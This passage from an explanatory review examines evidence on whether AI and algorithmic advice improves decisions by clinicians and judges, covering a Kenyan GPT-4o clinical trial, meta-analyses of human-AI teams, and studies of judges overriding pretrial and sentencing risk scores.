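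A correct diagnosis must also lead to treatment if it is to improve a patient's health. Only 36 of 153 patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment in the control group, and 23 of 132 did in the group with the tool. Officers classified about 1,500 people in each group as at risk of diabetes but tested only 5 or 6 per cent of them. A tool that found many more people with these conditions would do little for their health unless follow-up testing and treatment also improved.

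Some of the gain may reflect more complete notes rather than better care. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and graders judged the care from those notes alone, so identical treatment could receive different grades. If officers did this, the advice affected the grade through the wording of the notes as well as through the decision, which violates the exclusion restriction when the grade is the outcome. Wording matters less for prescriptions, and the trial found no improvement in them. Officers handled antibiotics correctly for 42 per cent of feverish patients with the tool and 46 per cent without it, although these figures cover only 315 patients.

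Expert grades are still useful, because some benefits are too rare or too slow to appear in a two-week average. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an infant with a heart defect whom a Penda clinical officer named Njeri referred to a specialist. Njeri credits the tool and says that without it the child "would have just gone home". One such case could matter more than dozens of repeat visits for a cough, but the main outcome counts a missed defect as at most one failure, the same as a single repeat visit, and may not count it at all if it causes no trouble for two weeks. Graders could spot a missed defect at once if they had evidence from outside the officer's notes, such as a second examination.

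### What a trial report should contain

Readers can judge such results only if they know exactly what the researchers tested. CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, and in 2020 Liu and colleagues published an extension for trials of AI, called CONSORT-AI. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, what data went into it and how they handled poor or missing data. They should also describe the algorithm's output, how people used it in their decisions and what skills those people needed. They should analyse the algorithm's errors and state whether others can access the algorithm.

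Agweyu and colleagues, whose team included Liu, followed these rules. They report the release of GPT-4o, its settings and the parts of the record given to the model. They also published the full prompt, though OpenAI keeps the model private. Their analysis of errors is the review of 1,000 red alerts. The MASAI team gives the program's version and the cut-offs for each risk group. It also reports that the software failed on 342 mammograms. Radiologists read these in the usual way, and the researchers still counted them in the AI group, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, which OpenAI changes from time to time, so it is harder to know whether they all had the same model.

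Complete reporting also lets readers find problems that a label would hide. Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention-to-treat, but their flow chart shows that it leaves out 306 patients who saw officers from both groups and 254 who saw several officers from the same group. These exclusions could bias the results, because officers may be more likely to call in a colleague for difficult patients and the tool could affect how often they do so. Of the 254, 130 were in the group with the tool and 124 in the group without it, which makes a large bias unlikely.

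GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer model would probably give Penda's officers better advice, but most of the red alerts were already sound. The trial gives less reason to think that a better model alone would lead officers to act on the alerts or patients to start treatment.

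## Why does advice help in some settings and not in others?

In Dane County, advice changed decisions but had no detectable effect on outcomes. It seems to have made children safer in one Colorado county and hardly influenced caseworkers in another, and in Kenya it improved clinical records more clearly than patients' health. Disappointing results have five main explanations: the algorithm predicts no better than the person, the person has information the algorithm lacks, the person overrides good advice, the advice repeats what the person already knows, or the decision has little effect on the outcome.

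For a yes-or-no decision, a short formula connects the first four. Let d be the share of cases in which the person, working alone, would disagree with the algorithm, and let a be the share of those disagreements in which the algorithm is right. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the algorithm's answer with probability s₁ when it is right and s₀ when it is wrong. If advice never disturbs a decision on which the two already agree, the share of correct decisions rises by

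d × [a × s₁ − (1 − a) × s₀]

Advice that repeats what people know has a small d, and a poor algorithm has a small a. People who override good advice have a low s₁, while people with useful information of their own should have a low s₀. The formula does not cover the fifth explanation, because it measures only the number of correct decisions, not what they achieve.

In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, d was about a third, a was 0.62, s₁ was 0.34 and s₀ was 0.20. With these values, advice adds about 4.5 correct decisions per 100, and following the algorithm every time would add 8. People therefore did better with advice than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

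### What laboratory experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

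The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, people and algorithms together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but this gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for both:

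| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks, people with the AI's advice could have been more accurate than the AI alone. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which would widen the gap between s₁ and s₀. That is plausible, but nobody randomised people's skill, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

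The bird task also shows that an algorithm can help people who predict better than it does, as long as it is right in some of the cases they get wrong and they can tell which those are. A low AUC therefore does not fully explain a failed trial. Where the law requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is between people with advice and people alone, and people with advice do better on average.

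### Newer models and the role of feedback

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

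The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would be expected if researchers had left disappointing small studies unpublished. The update also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides no direct evidence about scores like the PSA.

Explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the AI was right, which could account for these mixed results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers given afterwards. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback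 of this kind.

When people received explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), but that estimate is based on 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomised feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

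Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. But experiments without feedback may be a better guide for courts, because judges rarely learn whether they were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar point about a well-known experiment in which laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well. The participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

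### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation in every case. Because judges decided no cases without this advice, the study cannot estimate the effect of showing it. The researchers instead tested whether judges who overrode the recommendation made better choices than they would have made by following the algorithm's ranking of defendants.

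The court's shift system assigned cases to its 62 judges nearly at random among people arrested at the same time, so the judges faced similar defendants. For each judge, the researchers worked out whom the algorithm would have released if it had released the same share of people as the judge did. Holding that share fixed separates skill at prediction from leniency.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. To estimate this, the researchers took everyone below a given risk score and plotted, for each judge, the misconduct rate among released people against the release rate. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already released nearly everyone in this group, so the line did not have to extend far.

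The judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, at their actual release rates. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, but the rate among the 83 per cent who were released was 15.9 per cent. The rate among those held would therefore be only about 9 per cent, lower than among those released, but this estimate is very uncertain and the true rate could be as high as 20 per cent.

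The main result is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately, so it is unlikely that the judges were simply trying to prevent a different kind of misconduct.

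The study also tests whether information the algorithm lacks helps judges. About one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. The stronger and weaker judges overrode it about equally often, and for people who looked similar on paper. The researchers then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the data available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the model's predictions of their decisions. The stronger judges did better, so whatever else they considered improved their decisions.

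In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to hold low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Information that the algorithm lacks can therefore make overrides better or worse, depending on the judge.

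### When judges have other aims

Decision-makers may also override advice because they have a different goal. Virginia abolished parole in 1994. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state adopted risk assessment at sentencing to imprison fewer nonviolent offenders and so make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened to sentences and reoffending when judges began to receive the risk scores in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024).

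In their 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though this effect seemed to weaken over time. Yet they found no detectable fall in reoffending or incarceration.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, departures from the advice were related to defendants' age, marital status and employment, which were associated with leniency, and to race, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. Some of these departures may reflect bias, but others may be legitimate because a sentencing judge can consider blame and deterrence as well as risk. For example, a judge might think a young offender is less to blame, even if youth raises the predicted risk.

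Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They attribute the lack of detectable gains in either public safety or incarceration at least partly to judges' departures from the advice. The simulation supports this more clearly for incarceration than for reoffending. It also assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which is wrong if judges used other information well.

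Without randomised advice, the results of such a study also depend on the assumption that no other change in Virginia's courts produced the new sentencing pattern. The evidence that judges reacted to the scores is stronger than the evidence that the scores had no effect on crime, because other causes of reoffending could hide a modest effect.

### Advice that adds no information

Judges in Kentucky already had access to each defendant's risk level when the state added a recommendation. Albright used about 131,000 cases to test whether the recommendation had an effect of its own. Albright compared risk groups before and after the change, and also examined the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A score of 13 was moderate and came with advice to release the defendant without money bail, while a score of 14 was high and came with no advice.

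After the law changed, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient in cases scoring just below the cut-off than in those just above it. Before the change, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. The recommendation therefore accounts for about 6 points, or slightly less after allowing for judges who had not consulted the risk levels before the change. That is a large effect, because judges were lenient in only 16 per cent of cases with a score of 14.

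The subtraction works only if any other differences at the cut-off were the same size before and after the change. Prior felony convictions meet this condition, since they were more common just above the cut-off by a similar amount in both periods. A weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the change.

Advice can therefore change many decisions without giving judges new information about risk. Such advice can make judges more lenient or stricter, but it can't help them tell safe people from dangerous ones. Albright measured bail decisions but not later misconduct, so we don't know whether Kentucky's decisions improved. In Douglas County, by contrast, caseworkers received scores based on familiar information, without a recommendation. They mostly used the scores to confirm their own views, and their decisions changed little.

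### Decisions with little power

Even a correct decision may achieve little. Danser and colleagues suspected that this happened in Dane County because bail deterred hardly anyone. Their guess has some outside support. Ouss and Stevenson, whom Angelova and colleagues cite, found that requiring money bail does not change a person's risk of misconduct after release. If this also holds in Dane County, moving someone from a signature bond to a small sum they can pay costs them money without preventing misconduct.

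Angelova and colleagues study a more consequential decision, whether a person goes free or stays in jail. They estimate that letting the algorithm choose whom to release, while keeping release rates the same, would prevent about 300 misconduct offences a year. Equally good advice could therefore have a visible effect on crime in one court and none in another. Laboratory experiments cannot measure this difference because they score only the answers people give, not the effects of those answers.

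### What carries over to another court

A trial with few decision-makers is a weak guide to how others will respond. Among the 62 judges, the misconduct rate at the 90th percentile was 6.6 percentage points higher than at the 10th. Chance inflates that range, but judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second (a correlation of 0.64), so a large part of the difference was lasting. If one judge in ten overrides well, a trial with a single judge will usually not include one who does, however many cases it covers. Even a trial with 20 randomly chosen judges has a 12 per cent chance of including none.

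A court that adopts a risk score from elsewhere may attach a different recommendation to it. Kentucky advised leniency for every score below 14, which covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice. With a cut-off of 2, the same predictions would have led to advice to be stricter. A trial of one cut-off is therefore weak evidence of the effect of another.

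Laboratory results also transfer poorly to courtrooms because participants in experiments on predicting crime usually read only a short list of relevant facts, the same ones the algorithm uses. They have no information the algorithm lacks that could justify overriding it, and they face none of the distractions of a real hearing. These experiments can show how people react to an algorithm's prediction, but not whether a judge's reasons for ignoring it are good.

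### Results for a model that nobody uses any more

The 2026 meta-analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the language models now in use. The Kenyan trial published in 2026 tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models are more accurate, but they may not improve people's decisions by the same amount.

Under the formula, a more accurate model may improve people's decisions only slightly if they don't follow its advice more often. Suppose a new model raises a from 0.62 to 0.80, while d stays at one third and people switch as readily as before. The model alone becomes 12 percentage points more accurate, but people who use it gain only about 3 points because they still reject two-thirds of its good corrections. They would gain more if they noticed the improvement and followed the advice more often.

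*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides evidence of such a gap. Its data cover 667 people and two language models, the small Llama-3.1-8B and the much stronger GPT-4o. Even the weaker model significantly improved people's performance, and the large difference between the models when they worked alone became much smaller when people worked with them. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for a model so reliable that people learn to accept nearly all its suggestions.

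A court or hospital can check part of this before it relies on a trial from elsewhere. It can run the new algorithm for a few weeks without showing staff its recommendations, and count how often they differ from the staff's decisions. If they differ in only 4 per cent of cases, advice can correct at most 4 decisions in 100, whatever it achieved in the trial. In a court, selective labels make it harder to find out which was right when the two differ.
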